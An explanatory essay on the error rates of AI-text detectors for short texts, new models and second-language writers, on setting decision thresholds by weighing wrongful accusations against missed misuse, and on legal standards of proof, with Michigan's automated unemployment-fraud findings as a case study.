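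In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. At a threshold of 0.5, neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts, while Pangram flagged 14.9% of the newer ones and GPTZero flagged 8.9%.

Some of these flags may well be correct, since nobody knows which of the recent authors used AI. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology abstracts, while GPTZero flagged 1.1% and 15.2%. Karr and colleagues link this difference between fields to style, because texts with more long words and academic vocabulary got higher scores. But they measured that link on both original abstracts and AI rewrites together, so it does not show that an academic style alone triggers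 flags on human writing.

Neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts from political science and theology. If the detectors were mistaking the prose of these fields for AI writing, they should have flagged some of them. The results fit better with greater use of AI by recent authors in these fields, or with a change in how people write.

The study most clearly shows a risk for people who use AI to polish their own work. Karr and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to improve the prose of each abstract without showing it the rest of the article. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. They also told the model to make at least some changes and to make the text sound more human, so the editing went beyond correcting grammar. Many courses that forbid AI drafting would still allow such editing.

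At a threshold where Pangram flagged none of the unedited older abstracts, it still flagged almost two-thirds of the edited ones. This contradicts Jabarian and Imas's suggestion that schools could protect such editing by choosing a strict false-positive cap. A cap protects people who wrote without AI, but students can still be flagged for using AI in ways their course permits.

Moving the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 made little difference because few texts score in that range. Across it, Pangram flagged 15–16% of the recent originals and 80–85% of their edited versions, and missed 11–14% of all the AI rewrites. GPTZero flagged 9–10% of the originals and 48–49% of the edited versions, and missed about 38% of the rewrites. No threshold could have done well on every measure, because Karr and colleagues count a flag on an edited abstract as an error in one measure and as a correct detection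 in another.

Both detectors in this study missed almost all AI text that had been rewritten with tools meant to disguise its origin, although Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely resistant to the one such tool they tried. A student who openly uses AI to polish an original draft may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who cheats and disguises the AI text.

### Short texts

A threshold that works for essays can flag too many short answers written by people. Many detectors average a measurement over all of a text's tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. An average over fewer tokens varies more by chance, so the scores of short human texts are more spread out, and more of them reach a threshold set on long texts.

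Janga and Zhan calculate the size of the effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold with a false-positive rate of 1% lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average human score. For texts a quarter as long, the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same threshold lies only 1.16 standard deviations above the average. The false-positive rate is then 12.2%. In general:

false-positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

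Here n₀ is the length at which the tester set the threshold, z is the threshold's distance from the mean at that length in standard deviations (2.33 for a 1% rate), and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. At half that length, the 1% rate rises to 5%.

The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length, which is true of only some detectors. Janga and Zhan tested three openly available detectors with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. One of them, Binoculars, has a stable average, and its false-positive rate rose to 16.7% at 50 tokens and 29.4% at 10. Another detector measures how predictable the text is to a language model. Its average human score falls as texts get shorter, so its false-positive rate dropped to 1.0% at 10 tokens, but it also catches hardly any AI text of that length.

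One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each text length, which held the average false-positive rate at about 5% for all three detectors at every length tested. But the detectors still caught only 3% to 11% of AI texts at 10 tokens, compared with 36% to 59% at 200 tokens.

Janga and Zhan propose that a detector abstain when its detection rate at a given text length is clearly below a chosen minimum. The detector then reports that there is not enough text instead of giving a verdict. With a minimum of 80%, all three detectors would abstain at every length up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars would give verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. The study included no commercial detectors or full-length essays, so these percentages don't apply to a normal Turnitin report. But an instructor who pastes a two-sentence forum post into a detector should expect it to abstain,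 and should be suspicious if it returns a confident score.

Error rates can also differ between types of text, even when the threshold is calibrated on texts of the right length. With a threshold calibrated on a mixture of 50-token texts, one detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages, although its overall rate was close to 5%. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) also reports uneven results when detectors with fixed thresholds are applied to new subjects and new language models.

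### New language models

Developers train detectors on text from the AI models available at the time. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured what happens as new models appear. They took 4,000 abstracts published in PNAS between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them. The versions were released between June 2023 and August 2026. They then trained their own detectors and calibrated each to a 1% false-positive rate.

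A detector trained on the version it had to detect typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. For the other two, GPT-5 and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, they caught only 26.6% and 3.8%, although detection had been above 99% for the Meta version just before. A detector can therefore keep working through several releases and then fail at the next one, so its age is a poor guide to when it needs retraining.

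A detector trained on one version of a model tended to miss text from another when the two versions' word frequencies differed most. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest that operators could compare a new model's vocabulary with that of its predecessors for early warning of such failures, though they have not shown that the vocabulary change causes them.

A new language model lowers a detector's detection rate but doesn't change its false-positive rate, since the human texts stay the same. Innocent people are still worse off, because each flag becomes weaker evidence and an instructor who doesn't know this will trust it too much. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a fall in detection from 99% to 3.8% cuts the likelihood ratio from 99 to 3.8. If 10% of essays are AI-written and all of those come from the new model, the probability that a flagged essay is AI-written falls from 92% to 30%.

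Adding a new detector for every new model can increase false flags. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each of which wrongly flagged about 1% of human abstracts. When they counted a flag from any detector, the rate rose to 11.9%. A single detector trained on all 23 versions kept the rate at 0.8% but missed 34% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Calibrated together as one system, the 23 detectors had about the same false-flag rate as the single detector and missed one in six of the rewrites.

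Pangram showed the same pattern in the researchers' test. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, while its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Pangram had retired the tested version by the time the researchers published these figures. A published detection rate therefore needs a date, a detector version and a list of the models tested, and an operator should check it again after major releases.

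### Writers in a second language

The best-known evidence that detectors make more mistakes with some groups comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, according to Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders.

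The study also tested whether vocabulary was a cause. According to the reprint in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors flagged far fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had replaced their vocabulary with words more typical of a native speaker. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them. The detectors apparently flagged text for plain, predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary.

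The 61% figure describes detectors from 2023 and should not be used as an error rate for current products. After the study appeared, Turnitin reported that its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Turnitin was reporting on its own product, but Isley and colleagues provide independent support for newer detectors. They found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate in admissions essays by international applicants or by applicants who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests.

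Other recent results are less reassuring. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, cites a 2026 evaluation by Hadra and colleagues that again found high false-positive rates among learners of English. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, reports consistent disparities for dialect and informal English. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes the evidence of mistaken flags for autistic writers as anecdotal.

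Park and colleagues tested only manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service. They had no comparable texts by native speakers, so they could not compare the two groups. They instead compared each manuscript before and after a human editor had improved its English. Editing cut the false-positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Detectors evidently respond to different features of style, so a bias found in one product may be absent or even reversed in another.

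The evidence does not show that today's detectors generally discriminate against second-language writers, or that the problem has gone away. The admissions essays are the most relevant test for universities, but they came from applicants to a competitive postgraduate programme, who probably wrote better English than many first-year students. A college with weaker writers or shorter assignments would have to run its own test.

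### Unequal error rates at one threshold

Groups have different false-positive rates whenever their innocent members score differently. Suppose a class has 1,000 innocent students, and the threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate for 900 of them. The other 100 write more predictably, so their scores average one standard deviation higher. If scores follow a bell curve, about 9% of them reach the threshold. The detector then wrongly flags about nine students from each group, so the smaller group makes up a tenth of the class but half of the wrongly flagged students. This difference isn't visible in the overall false-positive rate, which is 1.8%.

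The table compares possible remedies under the assumption that AI-written essays score four standard deviations above the majority's average, with the same spread, no matter who submits them.

| Policy | False-positive rate, majority | False-positive rate, minority | Detection rate, majority | Detection rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, set for the majority | 1% | 9% | 95% | 95% |
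| A separate threshold for each group | 1% | 1% | 95% | 75% |
| One threshold, set for the minority | 0.04% | 1% | 75% | 75% |

Separate thresholds give innocent students in each group the same average risk, but the detector misses five times as much AI use in the minority group. The school would also have to record each student's first language or disability and decide who belongs to which group. Two students from different groups could hand in identical essays, and the detector would flag only one. Each group would need its own large calibration set, and some students would still face a much higher risk than their group's average.

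Equal false-positive rates would not make flags equally reliable either, because the groups may use AI at different rates. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic applicants in 2025. Even if its error rates were identical for both groups, a flag on a domestic applicant would be somewhat less likely to be right.

Setting one threshold for all students, based on the group with the highest scores, avoids most of these difficulties. The school doesn't need to know who belongs to that group, and identical essays get the same result. However, the detector misses more AI use among all students. This still seems the better choice for a school that considers wrongful accusations the worse error, as long as the detector catches enough AI use to be worth running.

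Garland argues that improving the detector can't always remove the conflict. The argument relies on the total variation distance between a group's writing and AI writing, which is the largest gap between detection rate and false-positive rate that any detector could achieve. It is the same quantity that Youden's rule maximises, but for the best possible detector. It follows that:

group's false-positive rate ≥ detection rate − total variation distance

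Suppose the distance between one student's writing and AI text is only 0.05, and the university requires a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every student. Then no detector can catch more than 6% of AI submissions. Garland also considers a university where 10% of students write this much like AI. There, a detector that catches 80% of AI text would flag at least 7.5% of human-written submissions.

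The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on how many people write like AI, which Garland acknowledges nobody has measured. Garland argues that the number is substantial partly because of the TOEFL results, which may reflect the weaknesses of the 2023 detectors. The admissions essays suggest a much smaller number. GPTZero's strictest setting flagged at most 0.3% of the pre-ChatGPT essays. If it also catches 80% of AI-written ones, the same formula implies that no more than 0.4% of those applicants wrote that much like AI.

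Those essays were about the applicants' own backgrounds and plans. Garland expects human and AI writing to differ more on personal topics than on tightly defined tasks, such as a 500-word summary of an article, and therefore recommends that universities measure false-positive rates separately for each group of students and type of task. Many colleges don't have enough essays to do this. A college would need more than 2,000 essays known to be written by humans from each group to have a good chance of telling a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 1%.

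## Weighing a wrongful accusation against a missed misuse

A school that knows how often its detector errs still has to decide whether, say, a 90% chance that a student cheated is enough to act on. The answer depends on how much harm a wrongful accusation does and how much a correct one prevents.

### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that a case is misuse, W the harm of acting against an innocent person, and M the harm that acting against a real misuser would prevent. If the operator acts, the expected harm is (1 − p) × W, because W occurs only when the person is innocent. If the operator does nothing, the expected harm is p × M. Acting is the better choice, or at least no worse, when p × M is at least (1 − p) × W. Rearranging gives the expected-cost rule:

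act if p ≥ W ÷ (W + M)

If a wrongful accusation and a missed misuse are equally harmful, the threshold for flagging is a 50% probability of misuse. If a wrongful accusation is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%. Only the ratio matters, so a school has to decide how many missed cases it would accept to avoid one wrongful accusation, but it doesn't have to express either harm in money.

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces the rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who derived the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. That probability is 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing H with W and B with M gives the formula above.

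In the medical version, B is the difference that treatment makes to a sick patient, which can be much smaller than the harm of the disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that if a drug prevents half as much illness with the same side effects, the probability of disease has to be twice as high before treatment is worthwhile. M is likewise the harm that intervention prevents. If banning an innocent customer does one unit of harm, and a ban completely stops a misuser who would otherwise do nine units, banning is worthwhile once the probability of misuse exceeds 10%. If nine out of ten banned misusers open a new account and carry on, a ban prevents only 0.9 units on average, and the threshold rises to 53% even though the misuse is just as dangerous.

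M is also a net figure. Staff time spent on a guilty student's case reduces it, and so does any suffering beyond what the offence deserves.

### A school that weighs the errors 20 to 1

If a school considers a wrongful accusation 20 times as bad as a missed case, its bar is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. This example assumes that AI wrote 10% of the school's essays. That figure is plausible for wholesale AI writing, since *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports that Turnitin found more than 80% AI-written content in 10% of Australian submissions. The table compares two thresholds over 10,000 essays.

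| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 85% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| AI essays flagged (of 1,000) | 850 | 600 |
| Human essays flagged (of 9,000) | 90 | 9 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 98.5% |
| Harm prevented, in units of M | 850 | 600 |
| Harm done, in units of M | 1,800 | 180 |

At the looser threshold, flags don't meet the 95% bar. If the school accused everyone flagged, it would do about twice as much harm as it prevented, so it would be better off without a detector. At the stricter threshold, the detector misses 250 more AI essays, but its flags meet the bar and the accusations prevent more harm than they cause.

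The same rule gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence needs:

likelihood ratio needed = (W ÷ M) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

| W ÷ M | Bar | Ratio needed at a 10% base rate | Ratio needed at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 | 99 |
| 5 | 83% | 45 | 495 |
| 20 | 95% | 180 | 1,980 |
| 100 | 99% | 900 | 9,900 |

The percentages in the second column make high thresholds look closer together than they are. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% requires evidence about five times as strong.

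Even an almost perfect detector may not justify acting on a flag if it detects something other than what the operator wants to prevent. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Jessica Hullman (2026) considers a conference that rejects papers flagged as entirely AI-written. She assumes that 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% leave both the thinking and the writing to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. Only the second group's papers deserve rejection. The detector flags the second and third groups alike and almost never flags the first, so about two-thirds of the flagged papers deserve rejection. If a wrongful rejection is twice as bad as a wrongful pass, the probability needed to justify rejection is also two-thirds, and the conference could reasonably accept or reject flagged papers. If the third group grows to 25% of authors and the first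 shrinks to 35%, the probability that a flagged paper deserves rejection falls to 62%, and a flag alone isn't enough to justify it.

A different rule would help here, but a better detector would not, because the detector's errors are already negligible. Hullman reports that the position-paper track of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, rejected 18% of submissions because Pangram had classified them as fully AI-generated. The track's call for papers had asked for work "substantially written by human authors". The third group also breaks that rule, so nearly every flag is correct.

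### The evidence at the cut-off

The positive predictive value is an average over strong and weak flags. In the example above, moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one flags 250 more AI essays and 81 more human ones. Only 76% of these additional flags are correct, compared with 90% of all flags.

An operator who sets a threshold should therefore look at the cases right at the cut-off. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (De Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) shows for medical tests that total expected harm is lowest where the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the cut-off equals the ratio needed in the formula above. For the school, that ratio is 180. Any lower score is too weak to act on, and a higher cut-off would let off students against whom the evidence is strong enough. The result assumes that higher scores are always stronger evidence of misuse.

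A classifier's flags can be accurate on average even when most of those near the threshold are wrong. In the study by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram caught 99.65% of the texts written by Claude Opus 4 with a false-positive cap of 0.5%. If 10% of texts were AI-written, about 96% of its flags would be right, just enough to meet a 95% bar. But under the study's strictest cap, with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, Pangram still caught 98.2%. Loosening the cap added 1.4 percentage points of detection and 0.45 points of false positives, so the likelihood ratio for the extra cases is only about 3. A student whose essay scored between the two thresholds would have a 26% chance of having used AI, so the school would be accusing about three innocent students for every guilty one in that range.

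A school would need a great deal of data to measure this precisely, because only about nine of the 1,992 human passages and 28 of the 1,992 AI passages fell between those two thresholds.

Youden's rule sets the threshold where the likelihood ratio is 1. De Paula and colleagues point out that this is optimal only when the two errors are equally harmful and misuse is as common as innocent use, or when a difference in harm offsets the difference in frequency. In their analysis of Covid antibody tests, thresholds that accounted for prevalence and the harm of each error reduced the estimated harm by up to 63% compared with Youden's rule.

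### What a false-positive cap implies

The results from Jabarian and Imas can be used to calculate the ratio of W to M that a cap of 1% or 0.5% implies. If a school chooses 0.5% over 1%, it must think the extra detections at 1% are not worth the extra wrongful flags. If it also rejects the strictest cap, it must think the extra detections at 0.5% are worth the extra wrongful flags. These two choices limit how much worse it can consider a wrongful accusation than a missed misuse. The table shows these limits for texts by Claude Opus 4 and a base rate of 10%.

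| Cap chosen | W ÷ M with Originality.ai | W ÷ M with Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.1 to 6.3 | 0.04 to 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.4 to 2.1 | 0.003 to 0.04 |

With Originality.ai, a 0.5% cap makes sense for a school that considers a wrongful accusation between about two and six times as bad as a missed case. With Pangram, a 1% cap makes sense only if a missed case is more than 20 times as bad as a wrongful accusation, the reverse of the example school's view. Pangram catches so much at stricter settings that loosening the cap catches almost nothing more. A school with a better detector should therefore choose a stricter cap.

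The implied ratio also depends on the base rate. If AI wrote half of the essays, every figure in the table would be nine times as high, and a 0.5% cap with Originality.ai would fit a ratio of 20 to 1. The exact limits are uncertain because they rest on a few passages, none of them student essays. But they are enough to show that a 1% cap, which sounds cautious, can be consistent with almost any view of how serious wrongful accusations are.

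### Cheap refusals and catastrophic harms

An AI company can face a very different ratio. Suppose a model receives a request that might help someone make a biological weapon. A wrongful refusal wastes a few minutes of an innocent student's or researcher's time, which can count as one unit of harm. Answering a real attacker would do 10,000 units of harm on average, after allowing for the chance that the attack fails or that the attacker finds the information elsewhere. The threshold for refusing is then a probability of 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01%, that the requester is an attacker.

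Now suppose the company is considering banning the user and reporting them to the police. That might do 5,000 units of harm to an innocent person. It also prevents less harm than the refusal, which has already withheld the dangerous answer. The ban and report prevent only the harm an attacker would go on to do by other means, perhaps 500 units. The threshold for accusing the user is therefore 5,000 ÷ 5,500, or about 91%.

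If 8% of flagged requests come from attackers, as in the earlier example of one million accounts, the company should refuse every flagged request but accuse nobody on the flag alone. Refusing 100 flagged requests does 92 units of harm to innocent users and prevents 80,000. Accusing all 100 users would do 460,000 units of harm and prevent a further 4,000.

Doctors make similar distinctions. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. Doctors want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy, because it is highly toxic.

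A company that used the full size of the catastrophe, 10,000 units, in both decisions would set the threshold for accusing people at 33%, which is far too low for a step that adds so little protection. With a 0.01% threshold for refusals, the company accepts up to 10,000 wrongful refusals for each attacker it stops, which is tolerable only while each refusal is a small inconvenience. For a vaccine researcher whose work consists of such questions, repeated refusals could make the model useless, and W would be much higher than one unit.

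### The cost of a wrongful accusation

The numbers for W in these examples are invented, and few studies have measured the real harm. Curtis and White (2026), in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, surveyed 22 students at two Australian universities who had been through a formal investigation. More than half reported extremely severe anxiety during it, a level found in the top 2% of the general population. Half reported severe symptoms of depression, and only three students were in the normal range for depression, anxiety and stress.

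The sample is tiny and the students were recalling past events. Some may have been guilty, and the investigations covered all kinds of misconduct, so the study does not isolate the effect of a false accusation of using AI. It does suggest that the investigation itself harms students, even if they are acquitted. Students reported more distress when the process took longer. One student whose case took about six weeks had to move back home.

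Some cases last much longer. One nursing student at Australian Catholic University waited six months while her transcript read "results withheld". Bergin (2025) reports that she was applying for graduate jobs when the accusation arrived. According to Futurism, the university's integrity officers asked accused students for their notes and entire internet search histories. The university recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% involving AI, according to internal documents described by Y94 (2025). The university said these figures were substantially overstated and that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation.

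Withholding results while a case is open is effectively a penalty, and it falls on every student the university refers. If the quarter whose cases were dismissed were innocent and the rest were guilty, 75% of referrals were correct. The penalty is then justified only if the harm it does to an innocent student is at most three times the harm it prevents when a student is guilty. Withholding a transcript for six months seems to prevent little harm, since the university could correct the grade later.

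Clearing one's name can cost more than the original penalty. Newsday reports that Orion Newby's family spent six figures on legal costs to clear his record. His mother told the newspaper that they had no choice because he risked expulsion. Few families could pay that much, so the same finding does more lasting damage to a poorer student. In ISTE+ASCD's *I Got Kicked Out of Class for Writing Too Well* (2026), an educator describes being removed halfway through an online course over a false accusation of using AI.

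Detectors also affect students who are never accused. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of British students, conducted for the study-support company Studiosity, in which three-quarters of those who used AI said they felt stressed that a detector would wrongly flag their work. Studiosity sells an alternative to detection, and some of these students may have been breaking the rules. W doesn't include this kind of harm for any single case, so a school should count it when deciding whether to run a detector at all.

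For an AI company's customers, W depends on how much they rely on the model. A casual user who loses an account can switch to a competitor the same day, but a long suspension could threaten a firm such as Belo, whose integrations depended on Claude.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The best measurements of mass false accusation come from a system that searched for unemployment fraud rather than AI writing. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that Michigan's auditor had found the state's unemployment agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. The state was short of money after the 2008 recession. In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, software that searched for benefit fraud, issued findings against claimants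 and billed them. The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015.

Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Of these, 40,195 were made by computer alone, and the agency reversed 85% of them, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The other 22,589 also involved an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, described in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

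Many of the errors had the same cause. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported that in one batch of about 14,000 reviewed cases, 72% of the reversals involved quarterly wages that it had averaged. A person who lost a job a few weeks into a quarter could therefore appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits. An error like this recurs in every similar case, so a large number of matching findings does not show that they are correct.

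Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS could find a mismatch in the records but could not distinguish an honest mistake from a lie, just as a text detector cannot determine whether a course allowed the AI use it finds. The agency could have reclaimed an overpayment without calling it fraud, so the accusation prevented additional harm only to the extent that the penalty deterred real fraudsters.

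Claimants had to repay their benefits with interest and a 400% penalty, according to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of them, describes a disabled veteran who had collected $8,946 and received a bill for more than $50,000. The agency took money from wages and tax refunds, and it sent many notices to old addresses, so some people learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal period had ended. Carr reports repossessed vehicles and foreclosed homes. Hundreds of people may have been forced into bankruptcy, according to ABI's *Jobless Errors Forced Hundreds of Bankruptcies*.

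If the reversals are a fair measure, findings made by the computer alone were right 15% of the time. The expected-cost rule justifies accusing people on that evidence only if letting one fraudster go does almost six times as much harm as ruining an innocent claimant, which is hard to defend. The agency, however, did not suffer from its mistakes. Kohl reports that its penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year after the system was introduced. An operator that profits from its own false positives should not be the only one to estimate W.

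Compensation came late and covered only some of the victims. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a judge approved a further $20 million settlement for the roughly 3,200 people who had joined the class action, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. According to Carr, about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused. The State of Michigan (2022) explains that an earlier court decision had excluded everyone whose money the agency first took before 9 March 2015.

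An operator can reduce W by changing what happens after a flag. In a 2017 legal agreement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised to send fraud findings by post as well as email, and to keep delaying collection during appeals. These measures reduce the harm from the software's errors without making it more accurate.

### The cost of a missed case

Missing AI use in a school does real harm, but the harm is spread thinly. Hullman argues that it is very hard to teach people to think if they don't write down their own ideas. A student who submits AI-written essays throughout a degree may graduate without having learned much, and employers who notice will trust the degree less. Nowak (2026), in *The procedures of investigating academic misconduct*, says misconduct has reached unprecedented levels, partly because of generative AI, and threatens the integrity of higher education. Nowak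 interviewed ten staff at one British university, so the study shows how serious some staff think the problem is but does not measure the damage.

Other students also lose if they compete for grades against AI-written work. *AI 'double-edged sword' increases anxiety among students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports on a YouGov survey of more than 1,200 Australian students, who worried about both unfair competition for grades and groundless accusations of cheating. The people at risk of a wrongful accusation are thus largely the same people detection is supposed to protect. A school could ask them how many undetected AI essays they would accept to avoid one false finding. Their answer would be easier to defend than a ratio of 20 picked because it sounds strict.

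Acting on a flag prevents only part of this harm. By the time a professor sees the essay, the student has already missed what they would have learned by writing it. A penalty can correct an undeserved grade, may persuade the student to write the next essay unaided, and may deter others. Deterrence is the best argument for a high M, since a school that never acts encourages everyone to use AI. But M falls if the school has other ways to protect its degrees. Curtis and White recommend more supervised exams and in-class presentations. If these make up most of a student's grade, an undetected AI essay does little damage, and the school can set a higher bar for accusations.

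In peer review, the main harm is the loss of reviewers' time. Hullman considers the flood of questionable AI-generated papers currently a bigger threat to science than discouraging researchers from writing with AI. She also warns that filtering papers with a detector rewards authors for removing the stylistic habits it detects without improving their research. As more authors do this, each rejection based on a detector prevents less harm.

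For AI companies, M varies far more from case to case. One missed user may write a clumsy scam message, another may break into a company's network, and a third may be planning to kill people. A single bar for "misuse" would be too low for the first or too high for the third. M also depends on whether the user can get the same help elsewhere. Closing an account barely hinders a scammer who can get an equally good message from a freely downloadable model, but it could stop an attacker who needs a capability that only that company's model has. Companies therefore have the strongest case for acting on weak evidence when the harm is severe and their model offers help that people can't easily get elsewhere.

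### The objection from rights

Many people would reject the assumption behind all of this, that preventing enough misuse can outweigh a wrongful accusation. A student who did nothing wrong has a claim not to be punished, and telling her that the policy that ruined her year also caught 20 cheats doesn't seem to answer it. In the medical comparison, the same patient stands to gain from a treatment or suffer its side effects, and Djulbegovic and colleagues let the patient's own values set the weights. An innocent student bears all of W without being asked for her consent, while the benefits go mostly to other people.

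The Michigan lawsuit took a similar form. The claimants alleged that the agency had seized their property without due process, not that it had chosen an inefficient threshold. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court held that they could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution, according to the State of Michigan. Their complaint would have had force even if MiDAS had been right much more often.

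Taken literally, though, a right never to be wrongly accused would rule out all enforcement. If no amount of prevented harm can justify the risk of a wrongful accusation, W is infinite and the bar is 100%, which no detector score, witness, document or professor's judgement can reach. Some people would give up text detectors on these grounds, but few would give up every kind of evidence that is sometimes wrong. Misuse can also violate rights, because the victim of a fraud or an attack has a claim to protection, even if an institution is more directly responsible for the people it punishes than for those it fails to protect.

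A more workable version gives people a right to fair treatment and limits the risk that an institution may impose on them. The institution would have to show the accused the evidence and hear their reply before punishing them. It would also need a minimum probability of guilt for serious penalties, however large M is, as legal standards of proof do. Finally, it would need a maximum false-positive rate for every group of innocent people, so that the risk doesn't fall mainly on those who write in a second language. Within those limits, the institution can still use the expected-cost rule to choose a threshold.

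The objection also limits what may count towards M. Punishing an innocent student who looks guilty may deter cheats as well as punishing a guilty one, because other students can't tell the difference. An operator that counted this deterrence as a benefit could therefore value its own wrongful accusations. The definition of M avoids this by counting only the harm prevented by acting against real misusers. That restriction is hard to justify by adding up harms, since punishing innocent people can also deter misuse. It makes sense only if innocent people have a claim not to be used as a warning to others.

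## What legal standards of proof imply for a threshold

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a court acts against someone who may be innocent. Universities often borrow one of these legal standards for misconduct cases, so a school may already have committed to a minimum probability of guilt before it buys a detector.

### The standards and their probabilities

In ordinary civil cases in American and British courts, a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. American courts call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and British courts call it the balance of probabilities. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. American law also has an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for some civil cases with especially serious consequences.

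Judges usually avoid putting numbers on the two higher standards. But Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, cites a survey of American federal judges whose answers averaged 75% for clear and convincing evidence and 90% for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most judges put reasonable doubt between 80% and 100%, and a common rough figure is 95%.

| Standard | Usual probability | W ÷ M it implies | Likelihood ratio needed at a 10% base rate |
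|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance, or balance of probabilities | just over 50% | 1 | 9 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | about 75% | 3 | 27 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90–95% | 9–19 | 81–171 |

The third column gives the ratio W/M at which the expected-cost rule would produce the same probability. W is the harm of a wrongful finding, and M is the harm that a correct finding prevents.

British universities generally decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities. American universities commonly use the same standard, which they call preponderance of the evidence, though some require clear and convincing evidence. The usual legal defence of this standard is that a mistake favouring either side is equally bad. This is reasonable when two companies dispute a bill. A university that applies it to cheating implies that wrongly punishing a student is no worse than letting a guilty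 one go, though few of its staff would probably say so. A school that considers wrongful punishment 20 times worse needs a standard closer to the criminal one.

AI companies' terms generally let them suspend accounts on their own judgement and don't state a standard of proof. OpenAI completely blocks a user's identifier only for high-confidence violations, but does not say what probability counts as high confidence. A customer who sued over a mistaken ban would normally have to prove a breach of contract on the balance of probabilities, so the accused customer would bear the burden of proof.

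Meeting the same standard takes stronger evidence when the alleged conduct is rarer. Kaplow quotes the British judge Lord Hoffmann, who said it takes better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was a lioness than an Alsatian, although the standard in both cases is "more likely than not". For the same reason, the provider classifier has a much higher likelihood ratio than Schnell's detector but fails the preponderance standard among the million accounts, while Schnell's detector meets it at a base rate of 10%.

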